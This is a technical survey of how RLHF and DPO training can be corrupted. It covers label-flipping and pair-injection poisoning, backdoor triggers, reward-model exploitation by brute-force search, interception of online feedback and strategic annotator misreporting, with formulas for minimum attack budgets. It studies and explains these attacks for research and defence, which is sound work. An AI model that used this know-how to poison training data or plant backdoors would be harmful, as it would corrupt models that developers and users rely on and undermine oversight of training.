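# Exploitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback through brute-force and adversarial labelling

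## How human preferences train a model, and who could tamper with them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers turned to it because almost anyone can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write a rule for a good answer to most requests. Paid workers called annotators supply the judgements by comparing or rating answers. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to write answers that this predictor scores highly. The technique became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022.

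This training depends on sincere judgements and an accurate predictor, and an attacker can target either. Adversarial labelling means giving false judgements to mistrain the model. Brute-force search means trying many answers against the predictor, by repeated sampling or automated optimisation, until one scores higher than it should. This search can work even if every label is sincere, because any predictor that learns from a finite sample of opinions makes some errors.

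RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides a model's later training into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference tuning, which includes RLHF; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. False preferences therefore matter most where a program cannot check the answer. AI models now make many of the judgements that annotators once made, at far lower cost, but human data is still used. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but heavily biased. Noise makes a dishonest annotator harder to detect, and consistent bias helps an attacker who is looking for a scorer's blind spots.

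### Collecting preference pairs

The process starts with a model that can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning, which is training on written examples of good answers, teaches it to respond to requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a method that later work copied. The researchers hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts with example answers.

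The next step is to collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one dishonest ranking can put 36 false labels into the data, although Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs from each prompt so that a long ranking counted no more than a short one. Other developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert notes that training usually keeps only the winner, so a dishonest label on a close call then counts as much in the data as one on an obvious call.

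### Fitting the reward model

The predictor is called a reward model: it gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which picks words, with a small one that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer:

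$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, by minimising the following loss over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer marked as better and $y_l$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

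The slope of this loss determines how strongly each label moves the two scores. Its size is one minus the probability that the reward model already gives to that label. A label that agrees with the current scores therefore barely changes them, while a label that contradicts them changes them a lot, whether it corrects a mistake or is deliberately false.

The reward model uses the same weights to score answers to every prompt, so a label on one comparison also shifts the scores of answers that no annotator has seen. Developers want this because it lets a few tens of thousands of comparisons cover millions of requests, but it also lets a false label affect the scores of answers to other prompts.

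### Optimising the policy

The language model in training is called the policy, written $\pi$. It should earn high scores without wandering far from the model it started as, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The term on the right is the KL penalty. It averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become, and $\tau$ sets its weight (many papers write $\beta$). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the penalty is needed: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it trained on, and if the policy moves away from them, the scores become meaningless. The penalty was therefore an early defence against brute-force search, although it was not designed to stop attackers.

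This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)\cdot\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

An answer's final probability is its starting probability times $\exp(r/\tau)$, divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of that product over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for real text, so developers use algorithms that approximate the result. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists the usual ones, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

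PPO draws answers from the current policy, gets their scores, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second network predicted. Once an answer's probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, PPO stops pushing it further until the next batch is drawn. GRPO does without the second network. Instead, it draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so a single overrated answer can receive most of the positive reinforcement in its group.

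In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. This is the simplest form of brute-force search. It can select a good answer or a bad one that the reward model overrates, depending on how reliable its highest scores are.

### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also runs backwards. Solve it for the reward, and

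$$r(x,y)=\tau\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

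Each training step makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the steps are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks most wrongly. An attacker's false labels therefore act on the policy directly, and their effect does not have to carry through the fitting of a separate model and the sampling that follows.

Both routes need pairs. Most chatbot users give something simpler, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for exactly that. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose account of how people value gains and losses it borrows. Write $\rho$ for $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the rise in an answer's log-probability, and $z_0$ for a baseline, the policy's overall KL distance from the reference model. Then

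$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\tau(\rho-z_0)\big) & \text{thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\tau(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of rating counts, $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies, and $\tau$ plays much the same part as in DPO. In their tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO.

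DPO gives close to full weight to a pair that flatly contradicts the policy. Under KTO, a rating's influence fades as $\rho$ moves far from the baseline in either direction, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this helps the method ignore mislabelled data. It could also make KTO ignore correct labels that are hard to learn. An attacker who knows this can choose ratings that only mildly contradict the policy.

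### One hundred raters

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B to the same prompt, and 80 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of A winning is 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(80/20)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$. Each vote for A then contributes a gradient of size 0.2 towards widening the gap, and each vote for B contributes 0.8 towards narrowing it, so the two groups balance at $80\times 0.2=20\times 0.8=16$. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and $\tau=0.5$, the optimal policy favours A by $\exp(\ln 4/0.5)=4^2$, or 16 to 1.

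Now an attacker carries out label flips, reversing which answer a record marks as better, on some of A's votes.

| Votes flipped | A : B in the data | Reward gap | Policy's odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 : 20 | 1.39 | 16 to 1 |
| 10 | 70 : 30 | 0.85 | 5.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 60 : 40 | 0.41 | 2.25 to 1 |
| 30 | 50 : 50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 40 | 40 : 60 | −0.41 | 1 to 2.25 |

Flipping 30 votes from A to B erases the preference for A, and the first 10 flips alone cut A's odds by two thirds. An attacker who could only add votes would need 60 new ones for B to reach the same tie, because each flip removes a vote from A and adds one to B.

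The remaining numbers matter too. A smaller $\tau$ exaggerates whatever majority the data contain: at $\tau=0.1$ the honest votes favour A by about a million to one, and 40 flips favour B by 58 to 1. The starting point counts as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when a share $p$ of the labels favours A, the optimal DPO policy still makes B more probable whenever

$$(1-p)^{1/\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x) > p^{1/\tau}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)$$

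If the reference model already favors B by 4 to 1, flipping 14 labels puts B ahead, compared with 31 if the model starts even. False labels have the most effect when they push a model toward outputs it was already likely to produce.

Real data rarely contain 100 votes on one pair. Most pairs get only one label or a few, and the reward model combines labels from different pairs through its shared weights. The arithmetic therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the resources an attack on a real system would need.

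### Attackers, by what they control

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker controls. The rate means little unless we also know what the attacker can do to that data.

| The attacker controls | Who this might be | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | An annotator who receives finished prompts and answers | The text of both |
| Prompts and labels | An annotator who writes the prompt and then judges the answers | The text of the answers |
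| Whole injected pairs | A contributor to a shared dataset, or a data supplier | Everyone else's pairs, and the training settings |
| Ratings of a deployed chatbot | Any user | The text of the answers, and the developer's choice of which ratings to use |
| The training platform | A hosting company, an insider or an intruder | Very little |
| Queries to the reward model | Anyone who can submit answers and read their scores | The training data |

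*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotator who can change only labels as arguably the most realistic case. How realistic it is depends on how the developer organises the work. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) models its attacker on Anthropic's early data collection, where the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. It notes that giving the two jobs to different people could make the process more robust. An attacker who injects a pair has more freedom than under either arrangement, because they write both answers and can make them differ as much as the attack requires.

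Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Hypnosis* that even a chatbot user with no contract and no access to the data can choose prompts that make the model produce a desired falsehood some of the time, then reward it when it appears. A natural check is to limit how much each user can contribute. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts from each user ID, though a person may hold more than one.

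Someone who controls the training platform can replace the data, swap the reward model or lower $\tau$, and screening annotators doesn't prevent this. An attacker can also query a reward model to find answers it scores too highly, without tampering with the training data or labels. A policy finds such answers by accident during training, so they are a problem even when there is no attacker.

Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor unlocks harmful answers. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, or the developer's usual tests will expose it. In promotion, the attacker wants the model to favour a brand or repeat a claim to everyone who asks. Hillel and colleagues tried this with invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. The crudest aim is to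 make the model worse across the board, and routine testing has the best chance of catching it. Each study defines attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's aim is met, to suit its own aim, so a high rate for one aim does not show how difficult another is.

### Malice, carelessness and honest disagreement

Most labels that look wrong have nothing to do with an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) separates deliberate poisoning from ordinary noise, which it attributes to hard tasks, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators. The noise is large enough that InstructGPT's screened and trained contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If one of them began to reverse a random 5% of their labels, their expected agreement with colleagues would fall to about 70%, which a supervisor could easily blame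 on a difficult batch.

Careless raters weaken a preference, but the same number of raters working together maliciously weaken it more and can even reverse it. If 30 of the 100 raters in the earlier example, picked at random, toss a coin instead of reading, A can still expect about 71 votes, and the policy favours A by 6 to 1. If the same 30 all vote for B on purpose, A keeps 56 votes, and the policy favours it by only 1.6 to 1.

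Honest disagreement is harder to classify. The 20 people who preferred B may know something that the other 80 missed, or may simply want something else from a chatbot. Lambert lists it as an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as a signal. A filter that deletes minority labels as suspicious will delete these people's labels too. Other annotators exaggerate their preferences to get a model that suits them. Unlike saboteurs, they don't want to break the model, but their labels are still false. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as voters who may do better by misreporting their preferences once they understand how the developer combines their labels. A training rule is called strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

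### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove how many false labels are enough, or which training rules remove the reason to lie, for every system that meets their assumptions, but real training may not meet them. For instance, Kusaka and colleagues let their attacker shift the probability of a label by any fraction, whereas a real annotator must choose one answer or the other. They ran experiments to see how much this difference mattered.

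Controlled experiments establish cause by poisoning a known share of the data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data. Researchers usually simulate the annotators. Rando and Tramèr, for example, edited a public Anthropic dataset because hiring people to make new comparisons would have cost too much. They trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small compared with commercial chatbots.

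Observations of live systems cover real contractors, users and voters, but seldom include the labels they produce. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. An outsider who sees a model misbehave usually cannot trace the behaviour to particular judgements, and a lack of reported attacks may mean only that nobody was in a position to see one.

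Tests of defences measure whether a filter, a check on annotators or an audit of the finished model stops a given attack. They should also measure how many honest labels the defence throws away. Their results apply only to the attacks tested, because someone who knows how the filter works can falsify the labels on different pairs.

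## Theory: how many false labels an attacker needs

In the earlier example, all 100 raters judged the same pair, so every false vote had the same effect. In a real dataset, most labels belong to different pairs, and the number an attacker needs to falsify depends on which ones they choose. Researchers have calculated the minimum for simplified models, where it can be calculated exactly.

These models describe each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features. In practice, researchers use the internal activations that a language model produces when it reads the answer, though a feature could also be something as simple as the answer's length. Training adjusts only the weight on each feature. A linear reward model scores an answer by the weighted sum of its features. In a log-linear policy, the logarithm of the answer's probability is the weighted sum plus a constant that depends only on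 the prompt.

### What one flip does

Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty, which appeared as $\tau$ in the earlier formulas. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves that flipping one label under log-linear DPO changes the gradient of the loss by

$$\Delta g=\beta v$$

whatever the policy's current parameters are.

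The proof again uses the fact that a label pulls on the model with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. Flipping the label removes this pull and adds an opposite one of strength $p$, so the total change is $(1-p)+p=1$ however confident the model was. The removed and added pulls each contribute half of this change when the model was undecided, and the added pull contributes more as the model's confidence in the true label rises.

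The same rule applies to the 100 raters. At a tie the model gives every label a probability of one half, so the 80 votes for A pull with a combined strength of 40 and the 20 votes for B with a strength of 10. Each flip reduces the difference of 30 by 1, so 30 flips produced a tie.

Because the shifts stay constant, an attacker can choose which labels to flip before training starts. They pick the parameters they want the policy to end with and calculate $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the honest loss at that point. Then they look for pairs whose shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$. Flipping those labels makes the gradient zero at the chosen parameters, so training converges there. The proof includes regularisation, a penalty for moving the parameters away from the reference model, which guarantees that the gradient is zero at only one point.

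Suppose the model has a single feature and the attacker needs a total shift of $10\beta$. If the answers in each available pair differ by only 0.1 on that feature, each flip contributes $0.1\beta$ and the attack takes 100 flips. If they differ by 1, 10 flips are enough. The theory assumes that every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, so the difference $v$ between two answers has length at most 2. The attack therefore needs at least 5 flips here, and in general at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$. An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of $2\beta$ may need fewer, because the lower limit falls from 5 flips to 4.

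The required shift is a sum over the honest pairs, so with twice as many honest pairs of the same kind, the attacker would need about twice as many flips. In this model, the share of false labels therefore matters more than their number if the attacker wants to reverse a preference found throughout the honest data. The factor $\beta$ scales the effect of the honest pairs as well as that of the flips, so lowering $\beta$ does not by itself increase the number of flips needed.

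### Finding a cheaper set of flips

With thousands of features, flipping a label to influence one feature also affects others. Two answers that differ in length usually differ in tone and accuracy too, so the attacker has to choose flips that add up to the right total on every feature at once.

Kusaka and colleagues start from an attack that somebody has already designed and look for a cheaper one that trains the same reward model. Let $N$ be the number of pairs and $n$ the number of features. For pair $i$, $\phi_i$ is the feature difference between the first answer and the second, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that the label favours the first. The Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum when

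$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\theta_i-p_i)\,\phi_i=0$$

where $p_i$ is the reward model's own prediction. The labels enter this equation only through the $n$ totals $\sum_i\theta_i\phi_i$. Two sets of labels with the same totals therefore train the same reward model, even if they disagree on thousands of individual pairs.

Now put the differences $\phi_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $\theta_O$ hold the honest label probabilities and $\theta_A$ those of the original attack. The cheapest equivalent attack solves

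$$\min_{\zeta}\ \|\zeta\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad 0\le\theta_O+\zeta\le 1$$

Here $\zeta$ lists the changes to the label probabilities, and $\|\zeta\|_1$ adds up their sizes. The equation preserves the $n$ totals of the original attack, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. The problem is a convex programme, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. With this objective it is also a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

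The equation shows why an attack needs few flips when there are few features and much data. The attacker chooses $N$ changes but has to match only $n$ totals. If there are 50 times as many pairs as features, many different attacks give the same totals, and the attacker can pick the one with the fewest flips. If there are at least as many features as pairs, the totals normally determine every label, so the attacker cannot reduce the number of flips. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that a richer set of features never reduces the number of flips needed, provided that it can express everything the smaller set could.

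They bound the minimum cost from both sides. Let $d=\theta_A-\theta_O$ be the original attack, and let $P=\Phi^{\dagger}\Phi$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Phi$. Multiplying by $P$ keeps the part of $d$ that affects the totals and removes the part that cancels out. The lower bound is

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty}$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of $Pd$ divided by its largest entry. The upper bound is $\|Pd\|_1$ or the original cost, whichever is smaller, as long as adding $Pd$ to the honest labels keeps every probability between 0 and 1. If some probabilities would fall outside that range, the attacker has to mix $Pd$ with the original attack, which pushes the bound back towards the original cost. When the original attack uses ordinary yes-or-no labels, the mixture consists entirely of the original attack, so the upper bound promises no saving. Solving the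 programme may still find one.

A developer can use the lower bound to judge how far to trust annotators. If the theory's assumptions hold, untrusted people who supply $k$ of the labels cannot produce any reward model whose lower bound is above $k$.

Real labels are whole numbers, so Kusaka and colleagues round the linear programme's fractional solution. If each pair has one label, the programme has an optimal solution with at most $n$ fractional labels, so rounding distorts the solution less as the dataset grows. On artificial data with random features, the programme began to reduce the number of flips needed once there were about five times as many pairs as features. In large datasets of this kind, rounding changed the reward model's predictions about a tenth as much as the attack did.

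In their language-model tests, Kusaka and colleagues used RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips labels so that the trained model writes longer answers. They set it to flip 5% of the labels, used their programme to find a version that flips fewer, and trained three open models with DPO on each set of labels. The datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 pairs, and HH-RLHF, with 160,800. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on unflipped labels.

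| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
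| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The saving grows with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts, but it is modest. In the best case, the attack on HH-RLHF shrinks from about 8,000 flips to about 5,600, or from 5% of the labels to 3.5%, and loses half its effect. An attacker who left out 30% of the flips would also expect a weaker effect, so part of this saving may come only from running a smaller attack. For the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, the drop in added length is smaller than the standard error of the original attack, and there is only weak evidence that the attack became less effective.

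Kusaka and colleagues also tried a dataset of 3,820 pairs and set aside a fifth of it for testing. That left fewer pairs than features, and the programme did not reduce the number of false labels the attacker needed.

### When a budget is too small

If each label must be either flipped or left unchanged, the attacker must find the smallest set of pairs whose shifts add up to $-g^\dagger$. This is a sparse approximation problem, which means building a given vector from as few vectors in a fixed set as possible. Even deciding whether any set of flips works is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to many well-known hard problems.

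*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* offers two approximate methods. One treats the possible flip patterns as points on a grid and searches for a point near the target, with a penalty for each flip. Under certain conditions, minimizing the distance and penalty together gives the true minimum number of flips, but the search slows down quickly as the dataset grows. The other is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the pair whose shift lines up best with the remaining gap to the target and subtracts that shift, until it reaches the flip limit.

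The researchers tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with features from a small language model whose weights they froze. They picked pairs at random, set the target to the total shift that flipping those pairs would cause, and ran each method to recover them. With 7 flips hidden among 50 pairs, both methods found all seven, the grid search in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in 0.00014 seconds. The largest test had only 401 pairs. Every test had a solution by construction, so the results do not show how often an attacker could reach a target of their own choosing. In some runs, the retrained policy came about as close to the target when the search had picked many wrong pairs as when it had picked the right ones. The researchers attribute this to the small training sets.

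The theory can also prove that a budget is too small. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift that any single flip can cause, and let $\mu$ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel. No set of $K$ flips can reach the target exactly if

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit on the squared length of any sum of $K$ shifts. If a target needs a shift of $10\beta$ and the largest single shift is $\beta$, the formula rules out every attack with 9 or fewer flips when $\mu=1$, 20 or fewer when $\mu=0.2$, and 99 or fewer when all the shifts are at right angles. Flips add up efficiently when many pairs are similar, so repetitive data help the attacker. $\mu$ was 0.81 in a random sample of 401 pairs from the Stanford dataset, and 0.26 in a sample of the same size that the researchers had selected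 for variety.

A developer would struggle to use this certificate, because the calculation requires the honest labels and the attacker's target. It also covers only one target at a time. An attacker who wants a chatbot to praise a brand would accept any of many policies, and some may take far fewer flips than the one the developer checked. If the inequality fails, that does not prove that an attack exists.

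### Injected pairs under RLHF and DPO

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many preference pairs an attacker needs to inject to make a developer's RLHF or DPO training produce a given policy. It assumes that the attacker can write two answers whose features differ in any way the attacker chooses.

Injected pairs have diminishing returns. Once the model has reached the attacker's target, it agrees with the injected labels, so they pull only weakly. Let $x$ be the gap that the target model sees between the two injected answers. Measured along the target's own weights, the pair contributes

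$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}$$

This expression peaks at $\xi\approx0.28$, when $x$ is about 1.28. If the attacker makes the answers differ more than that, each pair contributes less.

Without any honest data, only regularisation resists the attacker. Let $\lambda$ be its weight, $\omega^\dagger$ the reward weights that lead to the target policy, and $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ the parameters of the target and the reference model. If the attacker wants to hit the target exactly, then apart from rounding up to whole pairs,

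$$n_{\text{RLHF}}\le\frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2}{\xi},\qquad n_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\lambda\,\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{\xi}$$

If RLHF and DPO use the same features, the exact solution for the optimal policy gives $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. An attacker then needs at most about $\beta^2$ times as many injected pairs against RLHF as against DPO. With $\lambda=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and a target 4 units away from the reference model, the attacker needs 58 pairs against DPO and at most 15 against RLHF.

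Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. However, they use the same $\lambda$ for both methods, even though it regularizes reward weights in RLHF and policy parameters in DPO. A developer has no particular reason to set the two equal. If DPO's $\lambda$ is $\beta^2$ times RLHF's, the difference in this example disappears.

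Honest data make the comparison even less informative. With 1,000 honest pairs added to the same example, Nika and colleagues can guarantee that about 14,400 injected pairs are enough against RLHF. Their lower limit for DPO falls to 58 minus 1,000, which is negative and so rules out no attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites these results as showing that an attacker must inject a number of pairs proportional to the existing data. Nika and colleagues prove that such a number is sufficient, but a better attack might need fewer.

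The case without honest data is fairly realistic for a backdoor, because honest pairs almost never contain the secret trigger. The answers in those pairs do not differ on a feature that depends on the trigger, so their labels do not affect that feature's weight. In a linear model, only regularisation then limits the attacker's influence on that weight, and the number of injected pairs need not grow with the dataset. Flipping existing labels cannot create this backdoor, because every available pair has $v=0$ on the trigger-dependent feature. Experiments with poisoned datasets test whether real networks behave the same way.

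### Intercepting comparisons during training

The attacks described so far alter a dataset the developer has already collected. In online RLHF, the developer keeps collecting new comparisons during training, so the attacker's false labels also influence which comparisons the developer collects next.

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study a learner that compares each new behaviour $m$ times with a fixed baseline and converts the share of wins into a reward. The attacker sits between the learner and the human judges. When a behaviour follows the attacker's target policy, the attacker passes the judgements on unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces them with random results drawn as if the behaviour had earned a reward of zero. This makes the target policy the best available under the falsified rewards, so the learner moves towards it. Fewer behaviours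 then depart from the target, which leaves the attacker fewer judgements to falsify. The attacker must see every comparison and know the baseline's true reward.

Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of judgements the attacker falsifies. This limit grows with the square of the complexity of the possible reward functions and with the inverse square of the error the learner tolerates. The number of comparisons the learner requests without an attack grows in much the same way, so the limit does not show that falsifying a small share of them is enough for the attack to succeed.

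The simulated attack targeted an agent on an 11-by-11 grid, not a language model. Moving right earned the highest average reward, 0.8, and moving down the lowest, 0.2. Under attack, the agent learned to move down.

They also designed a defence against an attacker who can alter at most $C$ of the $m$ judgements on each behaviour. The developer collects more judgements and raises each behaviour's share of wins by a fraction $C/(C+m)$ of its distance from 1. This makes the learner more likely to keep exploring behaviours that the attacker has marked down. In the simulation, the defended agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time, the same rate as an undefended agent that was not under attack.

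However, the simulation was an easy test, because the attacker could alter fewer than one judgement in a million. With Yang and colleagues' settings, their formulas give an $m$ of about 8 trillion judgements per behaviour and a $C$ of about 5 million.

### What carries over to large networks

The least realistic assumption is that the features are fixed. Developers usually adjust the whole network when they train a language model, which changes the features too. The basic calculation for one flip still holds, because $(1-p)+p=1$ for any model. But $v$ becomes the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and those gradients depend on the current parameters. An attacker can still calculate them at the target and choose flips that make the target a resting point, but a large network may have many resting points, and training may stop at a different one. The lower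 limits and certificates for log-linear DPO therefore do not directly apply when the whole network is trained.

When the developer trains a separate reward model, the same calculation applies to its scores. The attack's success then also depends on how the developer uses those scores to train the policy, which the calculation does not cover.

Kusaka and colleagues work out the worst case for a developer who trains the features too. Training might settle on features that represent only the attacker's target reward. The $n$ totals then reduce to one, as in the one-feature example, and the feature is the gap in target reward between the two answers. The attacker therefore needs the fewest flips by choosing the pairs with the widest gaps. This gives a lower limit on the number of flips the attacker needs, but they consider it too pessimistic for practical use, because suitable features may not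 exist and training may not find them. In their experiments, however, they chose the flips using the features that each model had before training, then trained the whole model, and the answers still became longer.

The theory also assumes that the attacker has a lot of information. To calculate $g^\dagger$ or solve the linear programme, they need every pair in the dataset, the other annotators' labels and the model's features. They must also know how the developer will train, since a rule that discards suspicious pairs would remove some of their flips. An insider or an intruder might have all this, but a single annotator sees only their own work. Someone who labels 1% of HH-RLHF controls about 1,600 labels, while the smallest model in the experiments has 3,072 features. With fewer labels than features, the programme would normally save that person no flips, just as it saved none on the smallest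 dataset.

A lone annotator can still apply the lesson of the one-feature example, without knowing anyone else's labels, by falsifying labels on the pairs whose answers differ most in the feature they want to target. But if that feature is overall quality, a second annotator would also notice false labels most easily on those pairs.

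## Theory: self-interested labellers and training that tolerates false labels

An annotator can distort a model by exaggerating a preference, without calculating anything. Suppose five people each compare 100 pairs of answers, one formal and one casual. Four of them mildly prefer casual answers, and each chooses the formal one 40 times. The fifth mildly prefers formal answers and would honestly choose them 60 times. Their honest labels would favour casual answers by 280 to 220. If the fifth person instead chooses the formal answer 95 times, formal answers win by 255 to 245. A supervisor would find this hard to challenge, because the person really does prefer formal answers.

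Exaggeration works even better if the developer fits a separate reward for each person and then averages the rewards. The Bradley-Terry model turns 40 choices out of 100 into a reward gap of −0.41, and 95 out of 100 into a gap of 2.94, because such consistent choices imply a very strong preference. The fifth person's exaggeration moves the average gap from −0.24 to +0.26.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define exactly what it would take to remove the reason to do this. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the benefit that labeller $i$ gets from policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the training rule produces from everyone's labels. The rule is strategyproof if

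$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*,D_{-i}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every labeller, where $D_i^*$ is their honest data, $\tilde D_i$ is any dishonest alternative and $D_{-i}$ is whatever the others report. If lying can gain a labeller at most $\varepsilon$, the rule is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof. Honest labels still contain some randomness in this definition, because people choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities. A dishonest labeller chooses as if they had a different reward.

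### An election among answers

Standard reward training pools everyone's labels without using the labellers' identities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that training this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it.

The reason is the same balance that fixed the reward gap for the 100 raters. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. When training has finished, each answer's recorded wins match the wins that its score predicts:

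$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)+c\,r(a)$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant that comes from regularisation. The right-hand side rises with $r(a)$, so an answer with more recorded wins must have a higher score.

Voters can manipulate a Borda count. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two supporters of B report B, C, A instead, B wins by 7 points to 6. They lie only about A against C, so a supervisor who rechecks the labels comparing A with B finds nothing wrong. A reward model fitted to these labels gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of the labels on that pair favour A.

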